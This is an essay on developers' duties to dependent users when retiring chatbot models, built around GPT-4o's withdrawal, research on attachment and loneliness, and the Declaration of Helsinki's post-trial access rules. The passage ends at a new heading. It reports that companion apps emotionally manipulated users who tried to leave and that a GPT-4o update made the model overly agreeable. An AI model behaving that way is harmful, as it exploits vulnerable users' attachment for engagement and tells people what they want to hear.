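# What developers owe dependent users when they retire a conversational model

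## Retirement, dependence and the case of GPT-4o

A conversational AI model is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. So do companion apps like Replika and Character.AI, whose makers design them for a continuing personal relationship with an AI character. Developers release new models every few months and withdraw older ones, and most people switch to a newer model. Some find this difficult because they have arranged their work, a creative project or part of their emotional life around one model.

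Retirement is the date from which users can no longer reach a model in a given product. Deprecation is the announcement of the retirement and the period between the two. Companies use the words more loosely. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page for software developers, uses "deprecated" for models that still work but have a shutdown date. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company's help page for the general public, uses it for models that have already been retired.

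A dependent user is someone whose work, wellbeing or daily functioning would be noticeably worse for a time if the developer withdrew the model. The term is not a diagnosis. A novelist halfway through writing a book with the model's help can be dependent in this sense, and so can someone who talks to it every night because nobody else is awake.

### The model and the product around it

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Whoever keeps the weights can run the model again, even years later. But users never interact with the weights alone. When a user sends a message, the company's software adds it to the end of a much longer text, which contains the developer's system instructions (standing directions on tone, rules and tools), any notes the product has saved about the user, and the conversation so far. The model computes its reply from all of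 that. What people call its memory is mostly text that the product stores and inserts each time. Before any of this, a router (software that sorts incoming messages) may have picked a different model to answer.

OpenAI has changed each of these layers without changing the model name that users see. Its *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025. One added newer training data. The last also changed when GPT-4o saved memories, and OpenAI reversed it within days because the model had become too agreeable. In May 2025 the company edited GPT-4o's system instructions so that it would reliably call the image generator, and in January 2026 it used the same method to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. In August 2024 OpenAI told users that it would like to explain exactly how GPT-4o's new replies differed, but that measuring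 and communicating such differences was still a matter of research.

As Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, people usually cannot observe the configuration that produces an answer, so they have to infer what has changed from the model's behaviour. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o for a year is familiar with a character that has its own way of joking, a tolerance for tangents and a stock of shared references. If the developer deletes the saved notes, the voice stays the same, but the model no longer has any record that the user's sister is ill. If the developer keeps the notes but replaces the weights, the model can still discuss the sister, but in an unfamiliar tone. If the developer sends only the sad messages to a more cautious model, the familiar character comes and goes within one conversation. Whether or not there is a "somebody" there, all three changes can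 look to the user like somebody they knew has changed or left, because users recognise a pattern of behaviour that depends on the notes, the weights and the routing together.

### How access ends

Full retirement is the clearest case, though a model can be retired from one product and remain available in another. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept versions of the model in its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Replacing the default model is milder in principle. New chats go to a successor, but the old model remains available as a legacy option, which developers often limit to paying users or to the API. Users who never open the settings menu will find it hard to tell this from full retirement.

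A developer can also change a model's behaviour silently, sometimes without meaning to. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered, and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too, which people choose when they want longer reasoning. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. A developer may also remove a feature but keep the model. In May 2026 OpenAI dropped canvas, an editing workspace for longer documents and code, from its GPT-5.5 models, and let paying users keep it for a limited time through older models that were themselves due to be retired.

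Sometimes only one group loses access. When GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT in August 2025, VentureBeat reported that it was available to paying subscribers, whose plans started at $20 a month. People on the free plan had lost it permanently. In other cases, the whole company or service closes, as happened with the companion app Soulmate. Wu's literature review cites a study of that shutdown by Banks (2024), in which some users described a technical disappearance and others a death.

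How users lose a model affects what the developer can still put right. OpenAI was able to restore GPT-4o within days in 2025 because it still had the weights, staff and servers. A developer can also easily undo an unannounced change, provided somebody notices it. If the developer closes down, users may have nobody left to ask for a remedy.

### Practical and emotional dependence

Practical dependence means that a task goes worse without the model. The most visible cases are workflows, such as a sequence of prompts that a writer or programmer has tuned over months to one model's behaviour. Some people do not know they rely on a model at all. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that a plugin or chatbot set up in 2024 or 2025 and left untouched since might still be calling GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. The replacement that OpenAI recommends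 costs less per token (the unit of text by which developers pay), but by default it reasons before answering, which can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older code. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026), an article for Brazilian readers on an earlier round of shutdowns, warned more generally that a recommended substitute is not guaranteed to behave identically, and that anything expecting answers in a fixed format needs testing again.

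Emotional dependence is reliance on the model for comfort, company or a sense of being understood. In August 2025, one Reddit user wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some users complained of broken workflows that week, while others described bereavement.

The distinction is useful because the two losses call for different remedies. A practical user needs a successor that does the job, and can test whether it does. For an emotional user, a better performer may be no substitute, much as a more competent acquaintance does not replace a friend. But many people belong to both groups, so a developer who plans for "professional users" and "attached users" as separate populations will miscount both. According to a Forbes report cited by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位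 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), autistic and other neurodivergent users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their emotions and put thoughts into words. For them it was both a disability aid and a source of support. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that such users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it as a kind of journal. Johnson also expected some to grieve its loss as they would a friend's. In Wu's collection of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, 63% of those that cited personal support or a history of working together as a reason also cited trust or an emotional bond.

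### GPT-4o, May 2024 to December 2026

People had mourned a model in public before GPT-4o. According to Platformer, about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025, after Anthropic had shut the model off with two months' notice. But the GPT-4o case is far better documented, and OpenAI ended access to that model in several ways, one after another.

OpenAI announced GPT‑4o as its new flagship model on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). The model took in text, images and sound, and could answer speech in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. By Wu's count, it stayed the default in ChatGPT for 451 days.

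On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. During the launch broadcast, an employee demonstrated GPT-5 by having it write a eulogy for its predecessors. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company wanted to spare users a confusing choice of models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period, and that accounts lost the old models once they received GPT-5, with existing GPT-4o chats opening in the new model.

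Users protested at once, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage to decide for how long. By 12 August the model was back in the menu for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In an aside in a post about how attached people had become to particular models, Altman also conceded that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". That concession concerned practical dependence rather than attachment.

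After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI began sending some of its users' messages to other models. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the person had selected. Users noticed the switches later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that Willison reposted that the system worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI aimed to handle distress with more care, but for someone who had paid to keep GPT-4o as a confidant, emotional messages were now the most likely to go to a different model.

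On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. The company said it had brought the model back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It had since built that feedback into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It did not cite safety as a reason, although families had by then sued the company over conversations with GPT-4o.

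The usage figure is weaker evidence of users' preferences than it looks, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. According to 量子位, a petition raised this objection in early February and added that ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back manually. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, as OpenAI's wording suggests, it reflects the company's access rules as well as people's preferences. It still supports the narrower claim that few people were using the model.

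OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February. Users could still read their old conversations, but newer models answered any new messages in them. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that users build within ChatGPT, until 3 April.

GPT-4o's retirement has been slower in the API. OpenAI offers software developers dated snapshots, which do not change, and for a time it also offered `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which followed the version in ChatGPT.

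| Where access ended | Announced | Last day | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

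In early December 2026, software can still reach two versions of GPT-4o, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) listed the January shutdown as due. OpenAI gave notice of that shutdown for only half its six-month minimum for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice where safety or compliance requires it, but Digital Matters found no reason in the notice.

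The loss of `chatgpt-4o-latest` may have mattered more to attached users than the later dates. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to turn the version then in ChatGPT into a dated snapshot. According to Wu it never did, and the newest dated snapshot is from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that people were trying to rebuild their companions through the API in February. Once `chatgpt-4o-latest` was gone, they could reach only an older version of the model they had known. A coalition of campaigners is now asking OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not responded.

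OpenAI made GPT-4o and paid to run it. In August 2025, Altman promised its users notice before retiring the model, but he did not commit to keeping it indefinitely. Those users had done nothing unusual in taking up a product that the company offered them for daily use. Once people rely on a model, what may its developer do, and what must the developer do first?

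## Finding out who depends on a model and what its loss does

A developer can begin by estimating how many people would be noticeably worse off without the model, and by how much. Before the withdrawal, it can only look for signs: how much people use the model, whether they pick it over the default, what they answer in surveys, and whether their conversations suggest a crisis. Collecting any of this information reduces users' privacy somewhat, and each sign misses some of the people affected.

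### Signs of dependence

Usage is the easiest sign to measure. A developer already stores when each session began and how long it lasted, so it can identify accounts that open one model every day, or for hours at a time, without reading the conversations. These logs still reveal private information, since repeated sessions at 3 a.m. show when someone isn't sleeping. They are also a poor guide to need. A programmer may use a model all day and switch to another tomorrow, while someone who talks to it for ten minutes each night may have nobody else. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks. The change in users' loneliness varied with the age of their account, but not with the time they normally spent on AI each day.

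Companies can also cause heavy use themselves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion apps. All five responded to users' attempts to leave with emotional manipulation, such as accusing them of neglect, and these tactics increased engagement. When a model is used through an API, its developer sees only the customer's account. If a small company has built a companion on GPT-4o, OpenAI may see a single customer and not know about the thousands of people who depend on the companion.

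Choosing an old model over the default is better evidence, because it takes some effort, and the developer needs only a log of menu selections to measure it. But the measure is useless while the model is still the default, because everybody is on it whether they care or not. Most people also leave the menu alone, and someone who would badly miss GPT-4o might never have opened it. In August 2025 Altman gave figures, reposted by Willison (2025), for the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day. With GPT-5, that share rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus. So before GPT-5, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not switch to a reasoning model on a typical day, although they were paying for the choice.

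Developers can use surveys to ask users directly what they would do if the model were gone. The answers can distinguish a novelist from a lonely user who talks to the model at night, and people can decline to answer. Surveys also create a privacy risk, because the company then holds statements about loneliness or illness that it could link to an account.

The main weakness of a survey is that the heaviest users may be less likely to reply. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that those who had used the app most intensively were less likely to return for the second round. Survey answers also go out of date. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later, so a year-old survey may miss attachments that have formed since.

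A developer who counts only messages, and not the people who send them, will conclude that emotional use hardly matters. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) cites a poll finding that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Yet Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Both figures can be true because a person can send fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce.

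Searching conversations for signs of crisis is the most intrusive method, because a person or program has to read what users wrote at their worst moments. OpenAI has done this. The news site Mugglehead, citing an AI safety report, reported that OpenAI's data indicate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis and about 0.15% show signs of an unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT.

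When a condition is this rare, even a good classifier mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose 700 users in a million are in crisis, and a classifier is right about 90% of those who are and 90% of those who are not. It will flag 630 of the 700, along with nearly 100,000 others. That may be tolerable for estimating a total, because a statistician can correct for a known error rate, but it is a bad basis for deciding whom to contact. Crisis also differs from dependence. Someone may be desperate on their first evening with a model, while someone else may be calm because they have talked to it every evening for a year.

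Service outages also provide evidence of how losing a model affects users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found significant spikes in negative posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users when the service went down. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Because they could expect the service to come back, their reactions probably understate the effects of a permanent loss.

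A sensible developer would combine the less intrusive methods. It could use session and menu logs to decide whom to invite to a survey, including some light users and some who never switched from the default, without reading anyone's conversations.

### How many people are 0.1% of users?

OpenAI put GPT-4o's daily users at 0.1% in its retirement notice but did not explain whom it counted. News reports commonly converted this to about 800,000 people, which is 0.1% of the at least 800 million weekly ChatGPT users Altman reported in October 2025. Fortune (2026) calculated about 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users.

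Fortune's daily estimate is slightly too low to be consistent with the weekly one. If 800 million different people use a service in a week, at least a seventh of them, or 114 million, must use it on an average day. So if OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people using ChatGPT that day, at least 114,000 of them chose GPT-4o. The 800,000 figure is correct only if OpenAI divided one day's GPT-4o users by a whole week's ChatGPT users. Companies sometimes report percentages that way, but it is unclear from the notice whether OpenAI did.

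A third possible base for the 0.1% is paying subscribers, the only people who could still choose the model. That would mean 10,000 people for every 10 million subscribers, though OpenAI's wording makes this reading unlikely. The base also changes how popular the model looks. If 10 million people could choose GPT-4o and 100,000 did each day, the share was 1%, ten times the published figure. If 800,000 did, the share was 8%.

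A daily count also leaves out many people who don't use the model every day. If the typical GPT-4o user opened it three days a week, 100,000 users a day would mean about 233,000 different people over the week.

Not everyone who picked GPT-4o was dependent on it. Some presumably just liked its prose. The number of dependent users is the number who chose the model multiplied by the share who would be noticeably worse off without it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows that share. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the share assumed.

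| Base for the 0.1% | Chose GPT-4o each day | Dependent, if 5% are | If 25% are | If 60% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 480,000 |
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 million subscribers (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 6,000 |

The bottom-left and top-right estimates differ by a factor of almost a thousand. OpenAI could have removed most of that uncertainty by stating its base and surveying a few thousand of the people concerned.

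There is little public evidence on what share of users depend on a model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first wave of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The sample was 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read every post. About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as a creative business organised around the model, and about 27% expressed relational attachment. About 6% expressed both, so roughly a third expressed at least one.

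That third doesn't belong in the table. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and these people all cared enough to join a protest and were writing for an audience. Lai's numbers do support the conclusion that attachment was the more common theme among early protesters, and that a substantial minority complained about the effect on their work.

Counting protesters doesn't reliably show who depends on a model. Small (2026) reported that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, but some of them may never have used it much, and some of the people who depended on it most will have told nobody.

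Judging by OpenAI's two percentages, the GPT-4o count also seems to have missed much of the dependence on ChatGPT as a whole. If 0.15% of users were strongly attached to ChatGPT, 0.1% chose GPT-4o on a given day, and both figures are shares of the same group of users, then at least a third of the strongly attached were not choosing GPT-4o that day. Many of them were presumably talking to whatever model the company served them, and their dependence will become visible only when OpenAI retires that model.

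### When a companion changes or disappears

The best-known case before GPT-4o was the removal of a feature, not the retirement of a model. Luka, the company behind Replika, had let users engage in erotic roleplay with their companions. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Luka abruptly removed the function. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. Boles recounts that some of them felt it as a romantic rejection, though their companions kept their names and still answered. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

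In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues used this event and the August 2025 release of GPT-5 as natural experiments. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after each change, and classified them by tone, emotion and any mention of loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. In both communities, people wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

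Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are shares of the grieving posts, not of all posts or users. The share of negative posts can also rise either because the same people feel worse or because unhappy people post more while contented ones stay quiet. De Freitas told Boles that he could not say how far differences between users, such as having fewer offline friends, explained the effects. He expected heavy users to react more strongly than average ones.

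Angry customers post about many products, so the team also tried to separate grief from ordinary disappointment. They asked active Replika users how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion. They asked the same about an app, a brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car and a pet that the users were fond of. De Freitas reports that expected disappointment was not noticeably higher for the companion than for the rest, but expected mourning was higher than for any other technology and lower only than for a pet.

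Replika users also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The surveys support treating companion apps differently from general assistants, on average. But they record what people expect to feel, which people can overestimate or underestimate.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed or ended something that users had an ongoing relationship with. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model. The others included message limits, new content filters and changes of the underlying model. Companies acted for safety or legal compliance in 15 cases, for commercial reasons in 11 and for product development in five, with one case counted twice.

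For 19 of the events, the researchers could analyse Reddit discussion: 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They scored every item for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression, using software that had learned from communities such as r/SuicideWatch, and scored grief with a list of words. Then they fitted a model which, in simplified form, is

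expected level on day *t* = baseline + trend × *t* + controls + jump + (change in trend × *t*)

where the last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption onwards. The controls are the same scores for three communities that the event should not have affected, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They absorb anything that was making Reddit in general gloomier that week. The jump is the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether it fades.

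For an average event, the odds of an item expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These shifts are modest: if 20 posts in every 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would afterwards. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that just includes no change. Do and colleagues kept it because their looser rule limits the expected share of findings with the wrong direction to 5%.

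The differences between events were larger. The researchers asked whether each change had removed or substantially restricted something that sustained the relationship. Replika's removal of roleplay and the withdrawal of GPT-4o counted as such losses, but the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable did not. The immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher for events with such a loss than for those without, and for loneliness it was 35% higher. The immediate change in loneliness was also 49% higher when users got no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, than when they got some. Several of these effects weakened over the two weeks.

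These comparisons rest on few cases. Only eight of the 30 events left the relationship intact, and only eight came with any help, so each of those groups has at most eight events among the 19 analysed. For most events, the researchers also required a documented negative reaction, which leaves out changes that caused little upset. The software scores wording, and after a shutdown people write that a companion "died" or that they "lost" it. This could raise the scores for grief or suicidal expression without anybody being in more danger. Wording may also explain why events that broke the relationship were followed by grief language that was more intense but, oddly, also more positive, as one might expect if people were writing affectionate farewells.

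Even so, the study adds to the evidence from the Replika and GPT-5 cases, because the pattern holds across many companies rather than depending on one unusually angry community. It also gives developers a question to ask before any change, large or small: will users still be able to do what the relationship consisted of?

### When people stop using AI

Other evidence suggests that some users would be better off with less AI. The strongest such study is Zhao and colleagues' randomised trial of 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. Between May and July 2026, they assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message from another device.

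Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for. Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

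Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any count of Reddit posts. However, a fifth of the participants did not complete the final survey (26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group). Of those in the two-week group who did complete it, only 81% had fully kept to the ban. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers and got similar results.

For the year-long study of Character.AI users, an overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 people and heard from 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the start tended to be more involved a year later, and those who were more involved then reported lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing. The indirect link from early involvement to later wellbeing through continued involvement was tiny, between −0.02 and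 −0.03 in standardised units, and early involvement had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the association.

This is weaker evidence than the trial. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots reduce time with friends or people whose friendships are failing turn to chatbots. Because 63% of the original participants were missing, even careful corrections involve guesswork. On the other side, De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to a stranger did, and a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide.

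### Why both sets of findings can be true

The trial does not establish that a retirement benefits users, nor do the Reddit studies establish that it endangers them, because the researchers studied different people in different situations. People who post about a lost companion are mostly those who minded losing it. The trial was selective in the opposite direction, because Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a model to cope at night or to earn a living would probably have refused. Most trial participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially.

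Averages also hide rare harms. If 0.15% of ChatGPT users are strongly attached to it, a random group of 306 would include about 0.5 such people on average. A trial that size could find that most people cope well, and even benefit, without including anyone like the users who were distraught when GPT-4o disappeared. Not everyone in the trial benefited, either. In about 9% of their comments on their social lives, people in the two-week group said these were worse or mixed. A developer that retires a model used by 100,000 people a day has to plan for outcomes that a trial of this size would almost certainly miss.

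The participants had agreed to stop, knew the date and collected an $80 bonus if they held out, whereas GPT-4o's users in August 2025 had no say and learned of their loss on the day it happened. Lai concluded that the removal of choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a protest about users' rights, although a study of posts can show only that complaints about choice and about rights went together. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an interpretive study of how companion relationships end, also associates endings that users chose themselves with greater closure.

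The participants also knew that they would get the same assistant and their old conversations back after two weeks, which may have made the loss easier to tolerate. They lost every major AI assistant at once, which is why some of them turned to friends and relatives instead. A person who loses one model can open its successor or a competitor's product within a minute. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a retirement to bring the trial's social benefit, which seems to have come from having no AI to ask.

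So a user could be slightly worse off for having relied on a companion all year, and much worse off in the week it disappears. The harm from relying on it is a reason to help people depend on it less, but doesn't entitle a company to remove it without warning. Nor does the harm from losing it oblige the company to keep it running forever.

None of these researchers identified dependent users in advance and then followed them through the permanent loss of a model, which is the evidence a developer would most want. Banks came closest, with written answers from 58 Soulmate users around the time of that shutdown, but those answers describe an experience and cannot show how common it was or how long it lasted. The Reddit studies stop after 14 or 30 days, and they measure language, which is not enough for a diagnosis. They also cannot detect someone who stopped posting altogether. No one measured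 practical effects such as lost income, abandoned books, or what happened to the autistic users who had relied on GPT-4o to put their thoughts into words. When a model may itself be harmful, researchers also need to compare the users who lost it with similar people who kept it.

Developers are better placed than academics to fill these gaps. OpenAI knew which users were still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026. It could have asked them for permission to survey them before the retirement, a month after it and a year after it. It could also have let a random group of volunteers keep the model longer as a comparison.

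## What clinical research owes participants when a trial ends

A clinical trial ends on the experiment's schedule, and some participants still need the treatment afterwards. Post-trial access means continuing to supply that treatment to the people it helped. An organisation that retires a chatbot also stops supplying something that some people have come to need, but chatbot users have not enrolled in a trial, so developers may not owe them the same duties.

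The best-known statement of the duty is in the Declaration of Helsinki, a code of research ethics. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, first adopted it in 1964. The Declaration is not law, but it has influenced regulation in most countries. A trial's sponsor, often a drug company, organises the trial and usually pays for it. Researchers follow a written plan, the protocol, which an independent research ethics committee must approve before anyone enrols.

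### How the duty changed between 2000 and 2024

In *Declaration of Helsinki*, Kurihara, Kerpel-Fronius and colleagues (2024) trace the duty to a debate over placebo-controlled trials in poorer countries, where people might bear the risks of testing a drug and then be unable to afford it. According to the World Medical Association's *Clarification on Declaration of Helsinki*, one aim of the 2000 revision was to prevent double standards between research in industrialised and developing countries. The Association has reworded the duty four times since.

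| Version | What participants should get | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, paragraph 30 | The best proven methods that the study identified | Nobody named |
| 2004, note on paragraph 30 | Procedures found beneficial in the study, or other appropriate care | Whoever plans the study, by describing the arrangements in the protocol |
| 2008, paragraph 33 | A share of any benefits, such as the treatment, other care or other benefits | Nobody named |
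| 2013, paragraph 34 | A treatment found beneficial in the trial, if they still need it | Sponsors, researchers and host governments "should" provide for it |
| 2024, paragraph 34 | A treatment found beneficial and reasonably safe in the trial, if they still need it | Sponsors and researchers "must" arrange it; they, health systems or governments supply it |

The 2000 wording of the *Declaration of Helsinki* was that "every patient entered into the study should be assured of access" to the methods the study identified (World Medical Association, 2004). Sponsors replied that they could not guarantee treatment at the end of a trial (World Medical Association, *WMA work group seeks further advice on Declaration of Helsinki*). The bioethicist Udo Schuklenk thought the promise too narrow. His example, described in *Post-trial obligations in the Declaration of Helsinki 2013* (Mastroleo, 2016),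 is a volunteer who becomes infected with HIV during a vaccine trial. The volunteer needs HIV drugs, but a vaccine trial can only identify a vaccine, so the promise did not cover those drugs.

The World Medical Association's *Workgroup Report on the Revision of Paragraph 30* (2004) described three positions: leaving the paragraph unchanged, adding an explanatory note, and amending it, in some cases by deleting the principle. Any amendment needed 75% approval, and the workgroup gave the difficulty of reaching that figure as one reason against amending the paragraph.

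The Association settled on a note in October 2004. The reference to "other appropriate care" met Schuklenk's objection. But as Mastroleo points out, the note also used a weaker verb than the paragraph. Planners now had to "identify" access rather than assure it, and a sponsor could do that by describing a rather thin plan. The American consumer group Public Citizen had opposed any such note. In its *Letter Concerning Continuing Efforts to Amend Declaration of Helsinki*, it also objected to a proposed preamble, arguing that the preamble's only purpose could be "to dilute all that follows".

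In 2008 the Association recast the duty as a right to share in benefits. Mastroleo objects that this put a patient's treatment on the same level as any other benefit, so that a sponsor might offer something else instead. In *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, Kurihara, Greco and colleagues (2024) call the whole series of revisions a downgrading. The revisions had turned an assurance to patients into an item in the protocol for a committee to assess and a term in the consent process for volunteers to accept or refuse.

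The 2013 version named the responsible parties. According to Palacios (2013), in *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki*, it was the first version in the Declaration's 49 years to give governments a share of the responsibility. The 2013 version also dropped the phrase "other appropriate care". A member of the revising committee explained that African physicians had complained that community leaders were pressing people to enrol to secure the facilities that came with a trial. Mastroleo thinks dropping the phrase was the wrong remedy, because it left the volunteer in the vaccine trial unprotected again.

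The World Medical Association adopted the current *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) in October 2024. Its *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) explains the drafters' changes to paragraph 34, which covers access to treatment after a trial. The drafters replaced "should" with "must" after participants at a meeting on research in low-resource settings raised concerns. They made sponsors and researchers responsible for arranging access, but allowed health systems or governments to provide it. They added "reasonably safe" after first trying "safe and effective", which sounded too much like a regulator's term. Researchers must now give volunteers specific information about the arrangements as part of informed consent, and only a research ethics committee may approve an exception.

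Commenting on a draft, Kurihara and colleagues saw the exceptions clause as a critical problem. Their worry is reasonable, since the paragraph lists no grounds for granting an exception. Still, the 2013 text did not require a committee to approve departures from it. A sponsor that wants to provide nothing must now persuade a committee that is independent of the company.

### Benefit, need and advance planning

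The duty has always depended on benefit, but the standard has moved from "best proven" to "beneficial". Mastroleo illustrates the difference with Jay Weinstein, a New York firefighter whose leukaemia had reached its final phase by 1999. Only a bone marrow transplant could have saved him, and he had no donor. He joined an early trial of imatinib, improved, and kept taking the drug after the trial. Nobody had yet run the large comparative trials that regulators require as proof that a drug works, but his doctors did not need them to judge that imatinib was his best option.

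How strongly one patient's improvement suggests that a drug worked depends on the illness. Suppose 50 of every 100 people with some condition improve on a drug and 30 of every 100 improve on a placebo. If the people who improve on placebo would also have improved on the drug, then 30 of the 50 improvements would have happened anyway, and no doctor can tell which. Recovery from late-stage leukaemia is strong evidence because hardly anyone recovers unaided, while improvement in depression or chronic pain is weaker evidence because those conditions come and go.

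Palacios also points out that in a blinded trial neither the participant nor the researcher knows who is taking the drug, and finding out can take months after the trial ends. A participant who is doing well may be on placebo, and Palacios asks whether the researcher should then keep supplying the placebo. A drug can also fail overall even though one person did well on it. Palacios warns that doctors who continued it for that reason alone would be returning to anecdotal evidence.

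On Mastroleo's reading, participants have a continuing need if they have an unmet health need and no roughly equal treatment is available to them outside the trial. Healthy volunteers don't qualify, nor do people whose short illness is over. An uninsured American in a long diabetes study did qualify, and described the end of the study as the moment when the researchers "just cut the cord". Because the text covers "all participants", someone who received only the comparison treatment can also qualify once the trial shows that the new treatment works. No version of the text sets a time limit.

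Planning in advance matters because, before a trial, the ethics committee can refuse approval and volunteers can refuse to join. Once the trial is over, the sponsor has its data, and the committee and participants have little to bargain with. Nobody knows beforehand whether the drug works, so an honest plan has to set out what the sponsor will supply, and to whom, depending on the results.

### Why participants may be owed more than other patients

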